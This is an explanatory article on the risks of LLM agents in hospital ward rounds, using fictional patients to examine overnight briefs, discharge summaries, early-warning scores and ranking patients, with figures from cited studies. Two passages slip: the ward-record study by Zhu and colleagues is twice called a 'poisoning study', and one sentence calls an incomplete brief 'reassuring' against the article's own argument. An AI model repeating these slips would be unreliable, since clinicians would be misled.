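# Risks of AI agents in hospital ward rounds: overnight notes, discharge summaries and deterioration scores

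## What happens on a ward round, and which parts an AI agent can take over

A ward round is the daily visit in which a hospital team reviews each inpatient and decides the plan. It dates from the seventeenth century, when visiting physicians saw hospital patients at their beds much as they saw other patients at home. A modern round involves more people and far more text. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and therapists all write in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital store of notes, results, observations, prescriptions and orders, and someone has to read these entries before the team can decide the plan. Hospitals and software companies have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of this reading and writing.

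*Modern ward rounds*, the Royal College of Physicians' 2021 guidance, describes in detail how a British ward round should run. It acknowledges that few wards work this way consistently and that most UK rounds need considerable improvement, so its description reflects good practice rather than typical practice. The catalogue entry under the name of its co-publisher, the Royal College of Nursing, lists a revised edition for 2026.

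### One patient, from the evening observations to discharge

Ellen Marsh, a fictional patient, is 76 and has spent four days on a general medical ward with pneumonia. She is nearly well. This morning her doctors started her on ramipril, a blood-pressure tablet, and they hope to send her home tomorrow.

At nine in the evening a nurse measures Marsh's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and types the readings into the EHR. The software turns them into an early-warning score, which estimates the patient's risk of deteriorating. NHS hospitals in England use NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score 2, which gives points for readings outside the normal range. Marsh's total is low, so the nurse decides that routine observations are enough. Nobody checks that decision, although on most nights a check isn't needed.

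At two in the morning Marsh feels dizzy on her way to the toilet. Her blood pressure has fallen and her score has risen, so the nurse escalates, meaning she calls a more senior clinician because the patient may be deteriorating. The doctor on call covers several wards and has never met Marsh. He reads the last entry and the medicines chart, then examines her. He suspects the new tablet, withholds the next dose and orders a kidney blood test for the morning. His note is four lines long. By six her blood pressure is back to normal.

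The night nurse then hands over to the day nurse. The handover informs the board round, a short meeting where the whole team stands around a whiteboard or screen, goes through every patient on the ward and decides whom to see first. The Royal College of Physicians recommends the SORT order: the sick, then those going out today, then the rest, then those still to come in. Marsh could go in either of the first two groups, depending on whether the team knows about the two o'clock note.

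The consultant leads at the bedside, a junior doctor keeps the notes, and the nurse looking after Marsh reports how she is. A pharmacist joins them if the ward can spare one; the guidance cites evidence that a pharmacist's presence doubles the number of interventions that make a difference. The team reviews Marsh's observations, fluids, results, medicines, clot risk and mobility. The consultant permanently stops the ramipril. Marsh may go home if her blood pressure holds when she stands up and the blood test is normal, and her general practitioner (GP) should repeat the test in a week. The junior doctor types this in. The round's leader is accountable for the accuracy of the entry, whoever types it. The consultant may be accountable for twenty more entries, and the college advises taking a break after no more than 120 to 150 minutes, because concentration fails after that.

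In the afternoon the blood result comes back normal and the nurse checks the standing blood pressure. A junior doctor, who may have missed the round, then writes the discharge summary from the record. It records what happened in hospital and what must be done, for the patient's next clinicians. The pharmacist checks the list of medicines, Marsh goes home at four, and the summary goes to her GP.

By then the news about the ramipril has passed through the on-call doctor's note, the nurses' handover, the whiteboard, the ward-round entry and the summary, and it could have been lost at any of these points. The guidance warns that information becomes less accurate when colleagues relay it second- or third-hand, and that cutting and pasting text, or carrying it forward automatically, can replicate a mistake. These risks also exist on wards that don't use AI.

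### Three openings for software, and what makes a system an agent

Before the board round, software can search the night's entries and produce an overnight brief (a short summary of what has happened to each patient since the last round) and a suggested order for the visits. It can also monitor Marsh's scores through the night, alert someone when they worsen, and draft her discharge summary.

Of these, hospitals have used prediction software the longest and had the most trouble with it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes software that tries to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, early as a cautionary case. It also reports that nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against the use of unregulated algorithms on wards. Those tools mostly predict from data, while newer ones write text, and some of them work in several steps.

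An LLM agent is a large language model that works through several steps and uses tools, for example to search the EHR or file a draft. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes systems that produce a single response from systems that pursue a goal through planning, tool use and a sequence of actions. Tests of an agent therefore have to cover its steps as well as the final text.

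Duke University's health system has built one, and its design is public. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues describe a main model that receives a question in plain language, identifies the parts of the record it needs, and uses subsidiary models to fetch laboratory values, medicines and passages from notes. It then writes an answer in which each claim links to its source. If a doctor asks such a system what happened to Marsh overnight and the search step misses the two o'clock note, the answer will lack the one thing she needs to know, even if every other step works perfectly. The links won't help her much in spotting the omission, because they lead only to what the agent found.

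*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a more rigid design for discharge summaries. The model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adding what matters from each and tagging every new statement with its source. A final pass looks for unsupported claims. The developers set the order of these steps in advance, whereas in Scout the model chooses its own searches. Both differ from the obvious approach of pasting all the notes into one prompt and asking for a summary.

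An early-warning score is much simpler. NEWS2 applies a fixed table to a few measurements, so two nurses with the same readings get the same total, and either can check it by hand. The table doesn't cover medicines such as ramipril. An agent that reads the notes can link the fall in blood pressure to the new tablet, but it can also attribute the fall to something that never happened.

A scribe records the conversation at the bedside and turns it into a note, so it would catch the consultant's decision to stop the tablet but miss the events of the night unless somebody mentioned them aloud. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a scribe or an agent. Computer Weekly's *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS* describes Oracle's "Health Clinical AI Agent" as note-taking software: the clinician puts a phone near the patient, and afterwards reviews and approves the note. *HIMSS26*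 (Pennic, 2026) reports that in American hospitals the product of that name also draws on earlier progress notes and overnight events to draft inpatient documentation, which makes it a good deal closer to an agent.

### How much the system may do alone

What an agent could do to Marsh depends more on what the hospital lets it do than on how clever it is. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical systems into four levels. At L0 a system explains medicine in general terms. At L1 it extracts and summarises a patient's data, at L2 it recommends, and at L3 it plans and uses tools to prepare actions that a human must approve. Each level adds risks to those of the levels below it. A system that queues orders can still misread a note, and it can then queue an order based on that misreading.

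The highest level on their scale is supervised action. For ward work, it helps to add a level for unsupervised action and to separate summarising from drafting, because a draft is already written in the form that will enter the record.

| What the system does | Overnight notes and order of the round | Deterioration | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Lists the night's events | Shows the score beside recent drug changes | Lists the events of the stay |
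| Drafts | Proposes an order of visits | Words a message to the on-call doctor | Writes the summary for a doctor to edit |
| Queues an action for approval | Prepares a repeat blood test | Prepares an urgent review request | Prepares the summary and a referral for signature |
| Acts | Changes the list on the board | Pages the doctor itself | Sends the summary to the GP |

A draft-only agent's output reaches the record or the patient only after a clinician accepts it. An agent in the bottom row has write access, meaning permission to change the record, place orders or send messages itself.

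A discharge summary can mix these levels. "Doctors stopped ramipril on day five" summarises the record. "GP to repeat kidney function in one week" is also a summary if the consultant decided it, but it is a recommendation (L2 on the scale of Ye and colleagues) if the model supplied it, and the line looks the same in both cases.

### What hospitals use in 2026

Few hospitals have deployed true agents, and those with published results mostly read and summarise. Scout, one of these agents, was rolled out to more than 200 users at Duke from September 2025 and handled over 6,600 requests by the end of the year. In a trial alongside the pilot, 20 staff worked through 200 set cases, and average completion time fell from 9.7 minutes with the EHR alone to 6.0 with Scout. Accuracy, completeness and relevance were no worse with Scout, within a margin of half a point on a ten-point scale. The result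 is encouraging for chart search, but the cases involved tasks such as preparing for a cancer meeting or assessing a transplant patient, and staff were not running a ward while they completed them.

The NHS has moved faster with general office tools and scribes. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announces Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, for 505,000 staff. One expected use is by ward clerks, to help with discharge. The national rollout of scribes will reach inpatient wards later, as NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* gives priority to hospital appointments that need no overnight stay.

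Vendors promise more, with weaker evidence. Oracle began selling its inpatient note generation across the United States in March 2026 and claimed that the wider product had saved doctors over 200,000 hours. Its announcement also cites a 41% cut in documentation time, but that figure comes from outpatient care. In June, Ambience launched a suite for ward nurses. *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden* (Pennic, 2026) describes a summary of each patient before the shift starts, a chat tool for questions about the chart, and software that turns a nurse's spoken assessment into chart entries. The nurse must confirm each value before it enters the record. Neither announcement gives an error rate.

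A third group consists of research prototypes, which provide much of the evidence on discharge summaries. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study at five London hospitals that compared 645 drafts from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with 649 summaries by clinicians. Reviewers read all of them retrospectively, and no patient was discharged with an AI-written summary.

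Most documented discharge tools only produce drafts. Physicians in a pilot at Stanford received drafts by email and could ignore them, and the London drafts were used only in the study. The least clear case is a tool inside the EHR of a Dutch academic hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* is presented as an evaluation of a fully automated system, but blinded clinicians graded 292 pairs of texts, so we learn about the quality of the drafts and little about what would happen if they went out unread. The clinicians trusted 249 of the machine-written summaries, partly trusted 34 and rejected nine, a small share that a hospital would still want someone to catch.

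### Omissions, inaccuracies, hallucinations, and how studies score harm

Researchers generally sort mistakes in these texts into three types. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the record but missing from the output. For example, Marsh's summary doesn't mention that the doctors stopped her ramipril, so her GP prescribes it again. An inaccuracy is a fact from the record that the output states wrongly, such as a repeat blood test in one month when the consultant said one week. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the record supports, such as a cardiology appointment that nobody made.

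Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, distinguish inaccuracies from hallucinations by whether the correct value appears in the source. If the record says "one week" and the summary says "one month", that is an inaccuracy. If the record gives no interval, "one month" is a hallucination. They tested an early GPT-4, now long out of date, on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and their hallucination count depended partly on how the study was set up. The most common kind arose where the researchers had blacked out text to protect patients' identities and the model filled the gap. A hospital's live record has no such gaps. In the next most common kind, which would matter on any ward, the model listed follow-up with specialists that nobody had arranged.

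Omissions are harder to count than hallucinations or inaccuracies because someone must first decide what was relevant. The San Francisco reviewers agreed on omissions 92% of the time, compared with 94% for hallucinations and 96% for inaccuracies, though raw agreement tends to look high whenever most items contain no error. Automated checks can miss omissions altogether. Gao and colleagues had a second language model split Scout's answers into single claims and compare each with the chart, which can find false statements but cannot detect information the answers left out.

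All three types also measure the output only against the record, so they miss mistakes in the record itself. If the on-call doctor had written down the wrong drug at two in the morning, a summary that copied his note accurately would be counted as having no errors.

Several studies adapt a harm scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), an American government body, to judge how much a mistake matters. The original scale grades harm that has occurred, but in the adapted version a doctor grades the harm an error could cause.

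| Score | Potential consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Distress or inconvenience, such as brief anxiety or discomfort |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm, including greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The upper steps of the scale overlap (a lifelong injury fits both 4 and 5), and averages can hide severe errors. Williams and colleagues report a mean of 0.57 per error, based on scores assigned by a single physician. One error, a hallucination, scored 6. The patient had a migraine, but the summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke.

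A comparison can also miss a difference in potential harm if it scores only individual errors and not whole texts. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a blinded comparison of summaries for 100 hospital stays, reviewed by 22 senior physicians. The potential for harm per error was almost identical, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. But the model's summaries contained more errors, 2.91 each against 1.82, and reviewers gave them a higher harm score as whole texts, 0.84 against 0.36, though both scores are low.

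### Telling a new risk from an old one

The doctors in that study made nearly two errors per summary, so a machine's error rate means little by itself. The fair comparison is with the error rate of the people who do the same task now, at the end of a long round and with the phone ringing.

Some risks are the same whether a doctor or an agent does the work. A tired junior doctor can forget the ramipril, and so can an agent, and the GP who prescribes it again has the same problem in either case. Other risks are the same in kind but differ in frequency, scale or visibility. Errors in discharge summaries are one example, although it is unclear whether agents make this risk larger or smaller. The San Francisco physicians did better than the model, but in London, by Yesil's account, 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, against 26.2%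 of the model's. The studies used different models, patients and measures, so neither result refutes the other. Copied text is probably another example, since doctors have pasted old mistakes into new notes for years and an agent can do it in every note on the ward.

A risk is new in the strict sense only if it is absent when humans do the task. An AI agent that invents a follow-up appointment may look like a new risk, but a doctor can make the same error by assuming that a colleague booked it. A better candidate is an error that affects many patients at once, since junior doctors forget things one at a time. For example, a software update on a Monday night could make every draft in every hospital using the system leave out stopped medicines on Tuesday morning.

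## Reviewing overnight notes

By 7:30 a.m., Ellen Marsh's record holds a new set of observations, the on-call doctor's four-line note, a nursing entry, a withheld dose on the medicines chart and a request for a blood test. The day team has perhaps a minute for her before the board round. An agent that writes her overnight brief has to fetch these entries, put them in order, decide how to handle conflicts between them, and summarise them in two or three lines.

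### Finding the entries

Hospitals store observations and test results in tables, separate from the notes, and many summarising tools work mainly from the notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes notes as the primary input to the systems hospitals now use, including Epic's chart summaries and Stanford's ChatEHR. A tool that reads only notes will miss a blood result unless someone has mentioned it in one. Someone usually has by mid-afternoon, but at half past five in the morning the laboratory may have posted a result that no doctor has read or written about.

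An AI tool may receive only a few of a patient's notes. In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, doctors finishing a run of days on a ward can press a button to draft a handover. According to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025), the model receives the latest progress note from the patient's own team and specialists' notes from the previous 72 hours. That selection is sensible for a handover, and the doctor has to review and edit the draft. An overnight brief based on the same selection would leave out the night doctor's note on Marsh, because the doctor who saw her at two in the morning belongs neither to her team nor to a specialist service. The trial measures how long doctors spend on the handover, how exhausted they feel and how incoming colleagues rate its quality, but the listed outcomes don't include the number of missing facts.

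Scout, the Duke agent, searches more widely. It can look up when a patient started a medicine and then search for laboratory values from the following days, which would connect Marsh's ramipril with her kidney test. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a different design at a New York hospital. Fixed rules copied laboratory results, vital signs and medicines into a handover note for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward, and the language model wrote only the narrative parts. Because the model doesn't write the results table, it can't misquote a potassium level there.

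### Dates, copied text and contradictions

The time on a note often shows when someone filed it, which can be hours after the event. Suppose the on-call doctor finds that Marsh has low blood pressure at 02:00, goes to another ward and doesn't write the note until 04:15. If a nurse records a better reading at 03:30, an agent that sorts notes by filing time could wrongly report that Marsh's blood pressure fell a second time.

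*CliniCIRCA* (2026) presents a system for turning mental health notes into timelines. Human reviewers found that it made 608 timing errors across 52 notes, with at least one error in 50 of the notes. The coding was strict and counted dates that were too vague as errors, so many of these errors would do no harm. But in 151 of them, the system gave a hospital date to a medicine the patient was already taking before admission. Whether a medicine was started before or after admission can decide a diagnosis. If Marsh had taken ramipril at home for years, it would be a much less likely cause.

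Plans cause a related problem. Doctors often leave out verbs, so "CXR, repeat bloods, senior review" may list what has been done or what still needs doing. If the X-ray has not been done, a brief that says "chest X-ray done" removes a task from the day team's list. The agent can often settle the question by looking for an X-ray report or a laboratory result, provided that it searches outside the notes. Doctors make this sort of mistake too. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of records from a Chinese emergency ward, gives the example of physicians who recorded blood-pressure medicines as administered when the patient had never received them.

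Copied text makes this harder. Many doctors start today's note by pasting in yesterday's and editing it, so a sentence that was true on Monday can reappear on Tuesday and Wednesday under new dates. If a doctor corrects it on Thursday, the record contains three statements of the old fact and one of the new. An agent that treats repetition as confirmation will accept the old fact. Hartman and colleagues filtered out duplicate sentences, partly because their model, Llama-2, could take in only 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text. Newer models can take in far more, which removes one reason to filter out duplicates. Filters also need care, because one that keeps the latest copy of a repeated sentence will make an old finding look new.

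Vendors present the use of earlier notes as a strength, and Oracle (2026) calls it especially valuable on wards where several clinicians share the care. It helps a doctor who has just come on duty, but it can also carry yesterday's mistakes into today's draft, including any that the same product made.

When two entries conflict, trusting the newer one works well unless it is a pasted copy of something older. Gao and colleagues had people check all 187 claims in Scout's answers about five patients, and six lacked proper support. In some of these, Scout had made the opposite mistake, using outdated information although more recent notes contradicted it. Scout links every claim to its source, but the link doesn't reveal this kind of error because it opens a real passage that supports the claim. The reader has to look for the later note that contradicts it.

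Some conflicts are real, and a newer date doesn't resolve them. A patient may insist he feels fine while his oxygen level falls. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a set of intensive-care cases in which symptoms and measured signs disagree, because language-model systems typically do worse when the evidence is inconsistent. A brief can give both findings with their times instead of choosing between them. This takes one more line and leaves the judgement to someone who can examine the patient.

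### Cutting the night down to a few lines

Most of what clinicians write in a record doesn't belong in a summary. Lin and colleagues compared the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the accounts that clinicians later wrote of those stays. The notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per patient. A language model labelled 5.9% of them as directly included in the clinicians' accounts, 30.5% as indirectly related to something in the accounts, and 63.5% as unrelated. One night produces much less text than a whole stay, but most of the work in writing a brief is still deciding what to leave out, and that is where these systems make mistakes most often. In an evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians reading 147 AI-written chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

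The poisoning study by Zhu and colleagues is useful here because its models had almost nothing to search for. For each of 256 patients, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 received the first progress note and the attending physician's ward-round record, and wrote the record of the first round by a senior physician. Three senior emergency physicians compared the models' records with the originals in the chart, without knowing who or what had written each one.

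| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions per record | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies per record | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations per record | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| High-harm records (4 or more on the AHRQ-based scale) | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 5 of 256 (2.0%) | 2 of 256 (0.8%) |

The models left out more than twice as much as the physicians did, including changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations, although these facts were in the two notes they were given. They made up information no more often than the physicians did. The reviewers still gave DeepSeek the highest mark for overall quality, 24.14 out of 25 against 23.86 for the physicians, mostly because it wrote fuller accounts of alternative diagnoses and prognosis.

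The high-harm figures warrant more caution than Zhu and colleagues show. They report a statistically significant difference between the three groups (P = .02), but the same test on the printed counts gives a P value of about .16, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Fifteen high-harm records are too few to rank the models or to show that either is more dangerous than a physician. The evidence for a gap in omissions is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of errors.

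An omission can also turn into a false reassurance. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177 one day, above the study's threshold of 140, but the model's summary stated that blood pressure had "remained within normal limits". The patient was under remote monitoring, and a single case can't show how often this happens. But overnight briefs often use similar phrases, because "observations stable" is a natural way to summarise a dozen readings. If a brief didn't mention blood pressure, the reader could still wonder about it.

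Abbreviations are a smaller and less visible hazard. "PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism, pleural effusion or physical examination, and a doctor who knows the patient will usually know which. If a model writes the term out in full and gets it wrong, the reader sees a definite diagnosis where the abbreviation would have prompted a question. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports on a conference talk by nurses at Children's Health in Dallas, who assessed 117 AI summaries of surgeons' notes for children arriving in intensive care. They rated the AI versions above the surgeons' own in seven of nine respects, but found them not always accurate or up to date. The tool also replaced abbreviations with plain English, which took longer to read and sometimes made a nurse stop and ask whether the surgeon had meant that. Keeping the original abbreviation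 in brackets would take very little effort.

Older results look worse for the models, and the handover study by Hartman and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. Three emergency physicians reviewed paired notes for 50 patients and found incorrect content at a rate of 9.6% in the model's notes and 2.0% in the physicians' notes. Hallucinations were rare and mild. Missing information and faulty logic were more serious, receiving the second-worst safety grade in 8.7% and 7.3% of ratings respectively. The physicians' notes never received that grade for either problem.

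By contrast, in a later San Francisco comparison, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians read one-line summaries for 99 visits and scored the model's higher than physicians' for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). They found more context in the physicians' summaries, though these occasionally left out key details. A one-line patient history is easier to write than a full handover note, so better models may account for only part of the difference from the earlier result.

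### A normal potassium at three in the morning

David Cole, another fictional patient on Marsh's ward, is 71 and has chronic kidney disease. A blood sample taken at 19:00 shows a normal potassium of 4.8 millimoles per litre. At 03:00 an agent writes the overnight briefs for the whole ward. Cole passes very little urine during the night, so a nurse sends a second sample at 04:45, and at 05:30 the laboratory posts a potassium of 6.8. A level that high can stop the heart and needs immediate treatment. The laboratory telephones the ward, which is normal practice for such a result. The nurse who answers pages the on-call doctor, who is busy resuscitating another patient. The nurse then leaves to answer an alarm at another bed.

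The day team opens Cole's brief at 08:00. What they learn from it depends on a design choice that may have seemed trivial to whoever made it.

| What the brief displays | What the team reads at 08:00 | What they can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| No times | "Stable overnight. Potassium normal." | Nothing suggests that a newer result exists |
| Time of writing | "Written at 03:00. Potassium normal." | The last five hours are missing |
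| Time of writing and of each sample | "Written at 03:00. Potassium 4.8 (sample 19:00)." | The potassium is 13 hours old |
| Both times and a check for new results | "Written at 03:00. Potassium 4.8 (sample 19:00). New result at 05:30: 6.8." | Cole needs treatment now |

A brief that doesn't show a time is worse than no brief, because a doctor with nothing to read would have opened the results screen. Adding the time gives the team a reason to look, but a fairly weak one. Every brief on the ward carries the same 03:00, most are still correct, and after a week or two people will stop noticing it. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care medicine*, a 2026 review, advises that clinicians verify such summaries against the clinical record. That would save Cole, but a team that did it for every patient would be doing much of the work the brief was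 meant to spare them. The approach in the last row of the table avoids this and doesn't need a language model, because ordinary software can compare the time of the brief with the time of the newest result and display the difference.

Whether a hospital can add such a check depends on how it delivers the text. The Stanford system emailed its discharge drafts nightly, TechTarget reports, and an email does not update after it is sent. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation has built a tool for a heart and lung intensive care unit that writes summaries at the end of each shift. This makes the gap much shorter, but the tool also sends its summaries by email or to a Microsoft Teams channel. The doctors disliked the channel, and the institute is now developing a version inside the EHR, where a summary could at least appear beside the latest results.

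A doctor's handwritten list from 03:00 would be just as out of date by 08:00, but the doctor is usually still in the building and can mention the telephone call at handover if she has heard about it. The agent finished its work at 03:00 and will add nothing unless someone runs it again.

### What people lose at handover, and what only they can pass on

That safeguard works only if the handover happens and somebody mentions the potassium. Ibrahim (2025), in *Audit of the Handover in Resident Doctors' First On-call Rota*, counted 57 shift changes over three weeks in the Blackburn area of northern England. Eight (14%) had no handover, and only 16 (28%) had one both in person and in writing. *End-of-shift surgical handover* reports on 208 observed patient handovers at two hospitals. Fewer than half (48.5%) ended with a recommended plan, almost none began with how ill the patient was, and nobody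 repeated the information back to confirm they had understood it.

Written handovers help less than one might hope. *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* reports problems in the handover documents of 16 of the 28 patients who left intensive care out of hours, and of 8 of the 12 who left during the day. The most common fault in the out-of-hours group was the lack of a medical plan for ongoing problems. *Improving Compliance With Royal College of Surgeons Handover Standards* describes a hospital that introduced a colour-coded sheet for handing urology patients to the night doctor. A later audit found that the handover was still purely verbal and the night doctors still felt unprepared.

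Staff in the focus groups for *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* described patients who had needed an emergency team overnight but whose own doctors didn't discuss it the next morning. One junior doctor said there was no time to keep raising such things on a four-hour round while also entering all the orders. In *On-call handover*, Campling and Aubrey-Jones (2021) cite an investigation at a London hospital which found that the lack of a formal handover between doctors had contributed to a patient being harmed.

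Most of these are small local studies, and hospitals tend to audit handover where they already suspect a problem. Their percentages also can't be compared directly with those from the AI studies, because they mostly record whether a handover took place and what kinds of information it contained, while the AI studies count missing facts in a finished text. They do show that an agent that reads every note every night would replace a process that often loses information.

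People can also improve handovers without software. *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note*, by dfullington, describes the best-known attempt, a programme called I-PASS that nine hospitals tested across 10,740 admissions. The departing clinician gave a structured handover in writing and aloud, and the receiver summarised it back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. An agent could supply the written handover. The receiver's summary is harder to replace, because it lets the clinician who was there hear and correct a misunderstanding.

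The night nurse also knows things that never get recorded. She may have checked on Cole four times because he seemed vaguely wrong to her, or talked Marsh out of walking to the toilet alone. The Duke institute built its handover tool around free-text notes because they contain reasoning, intent and concern that the structured fields lack. But a worry that the nurse only voices at the desk isn't in the notes either, so an agent that can read only the record will miss it and describe a quiet night in its brief.

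One answer is to record the spoken handover. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* describes an early test in which language models sorted what nurses say into situation, background, assessment and recommendation, a standard order for passing on information. The transcripts were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a noisy morning handover. Nurses may also speak less frankly about a hunch or a colleague when they are being recorded.

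Another answer is to ask clinicians directly what they are unsure about. *Cocreating the ICU-PAUSE Tool for Intensive Care Unit–Ward Transitions* describes a template that junior doctors at three American hospitals helped to design for patients moving from intensive care to a ward. It has spaces for pending tests, high-risk medicines and anything the team is still unsure about. Santhosh and Lyons (2026), in *ICU-Ward Handoff Tool Is Easily Implemented and Adapted*, report that the template improved these handovers and that hospitals could easily adapt it. Both also co-wrote *PAUSE-Agents* (Amagai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a pipeline of AI agents that produces briefs for the same transfer with a clinician in the loop. The clinician's role in a task like this goes beyond catching mistakes, because software can find pending tests by itself but can report the team's uncertainty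 only if a doctor has expressed it.

The Scout trial shows how much the clinician adds. Each participant worked through five cases with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order. The senior doctors who had set the cases graded the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They scored the answers produced with Scout 0.84 points higher for completeness on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24). In the poisoning study, Zhu and colleagues graded the models' unedited text and found that its main weakness was leaving things out. The Duke participants were told to verify their work before handing it in, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

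The participants felt they had done slightly worse with Scout. The trial excluded anyone who already knew the patients, which made the comparison fair, but ward teams normally do know their patients. Doctors who have looked after Marsh since she was admitted would probably save less time with an agent than the participants did, and would be more likely to notice if her brief was wrong.

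## Deciding which patients to see first

At the board round, the team has 24 briefs and has to choose the order in which to see the patients. The SORT rule puts the sick first, but someone still has to judge who is sick and which of two sick patients can wait. An agent that suggests an order makes both judgements from text, before the day team has seen any of the patients.

### From 24 briefs to one list

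Much of the work on ranking with language models comes from search, where the items are documents rather than patients. *A Zero-shot Explainable Doctor Ranking Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the main methods, in which the model scores each item by itself, chooses between two items at a time, or reads the whole list and writes it out in order.

| Method | What the model reads at once | Model calls for 24 patients | Typical weakness |
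|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each patient alone | One brief | 24 | Ties |
| Comparing pairs | Two briefs | 276 | Choices that contradict each other |
| Ranking the whole list | All 24 briefs | 1 | Sensitivity to the order and length of the input |

Scores are easy to check, because a doctor can open one brief and ask why Marsh got a 2. But on a five-level scale, at least five of the 24 patients will share a score, and the software needs another rule to order them. If it uses bed numbers, how long those patients wait will depend on which bed they are in.

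Comparing patients in pairs removes most of the ties. For every pair, the model picks the patient who needs a doctor sooner, and the software ranks patients by how often they were picked. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this can be more accurate in theory, but that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Forty-eight patients would need 1,128 comparisons.

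If the model can process the whole list at once, it can compare all the patients with each other. If the list is too long for that, developers have the model sort a few patients at a time, working from the bottom of the list to the top. A patient who starts at the bottom then has to rank high in each batch to reach the top, and a single misjudgement can leave him near the bottom.

### How a sick patient ends up near the bottom

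David Cole's brief, written at 03:00, gives a normal potassium. All three methods would rank him low, and so would a flawless one, because his brief leaves out the result that makes him an emergency. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found language models more robust to missing data than conventional machine learning in emergency department triage. But a model would still have to rank Cole using the rest of his brief, which is reassuring.

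A model comparing two patients may also favour whichever brief comes first. To address this, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, gave the model each pair twice, in opposite orders. Doing the same on the ward would double the 276 calls to 552. They used patients' messages to their doctors, some with data from the health record, and graded urgency on six levels. On real messages from an American hospital, four models without special training picked the more urgent message in 80 to 90% of pairs when the two were at least four levels apart. When the messages were less than two levels apart, accuracy fell to between 51 and 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best specially trained model reached 72% on these close pairs. All the models were open and small by 2026 standards, and a language model had produced the urgency labels by reading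 clinicians' replies.

Pairwise choices can also go round in a circle: Marsh before Cole, Cole before a third patient, and the third patient before Marsh. No order satisfies all three choices, so the software has to break the circle somewhere. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting these circles before trusting a ranking. Their measure, which dates from much earlier work on human judges, is

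consistency = 1 − (circles found ÷ most circles possible).

Twenty-four patients form 2,024 groups of three, and at most 572 of these can be circular. A model that produced 57 circular groups would therefore score about 0.90.

A high score doesn't mean that the model would produce the same list again. On emergency department records, Pokharel and colleagues found that a Llama model's comparisons had the fewest contradictions within a run but the least agreement between runs, while a Qwen model showed the reverse. The models were again small, and some of the disagreement arose because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs. Hospitals still have reason to measure consistency both within and between runs, although neither measure will detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

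Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers between runs. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study unrelated to triage, overall performance was similar across three runs, but any two runs disagreed on 3 to 5% of 408 classifications. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, researchers ran every case ten times because they expected the answers to vary.

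Disagreement between runs can be a useful warning. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that makes each diagnosis five times and keeps only the cases where its answers closely agree. The system was 98.9% accurate in those cases, but they made up only 49.4% of the total. A ward can't set aside half its patients, but it could flag those whose position changes sharply between runs and have a doctor rank them.

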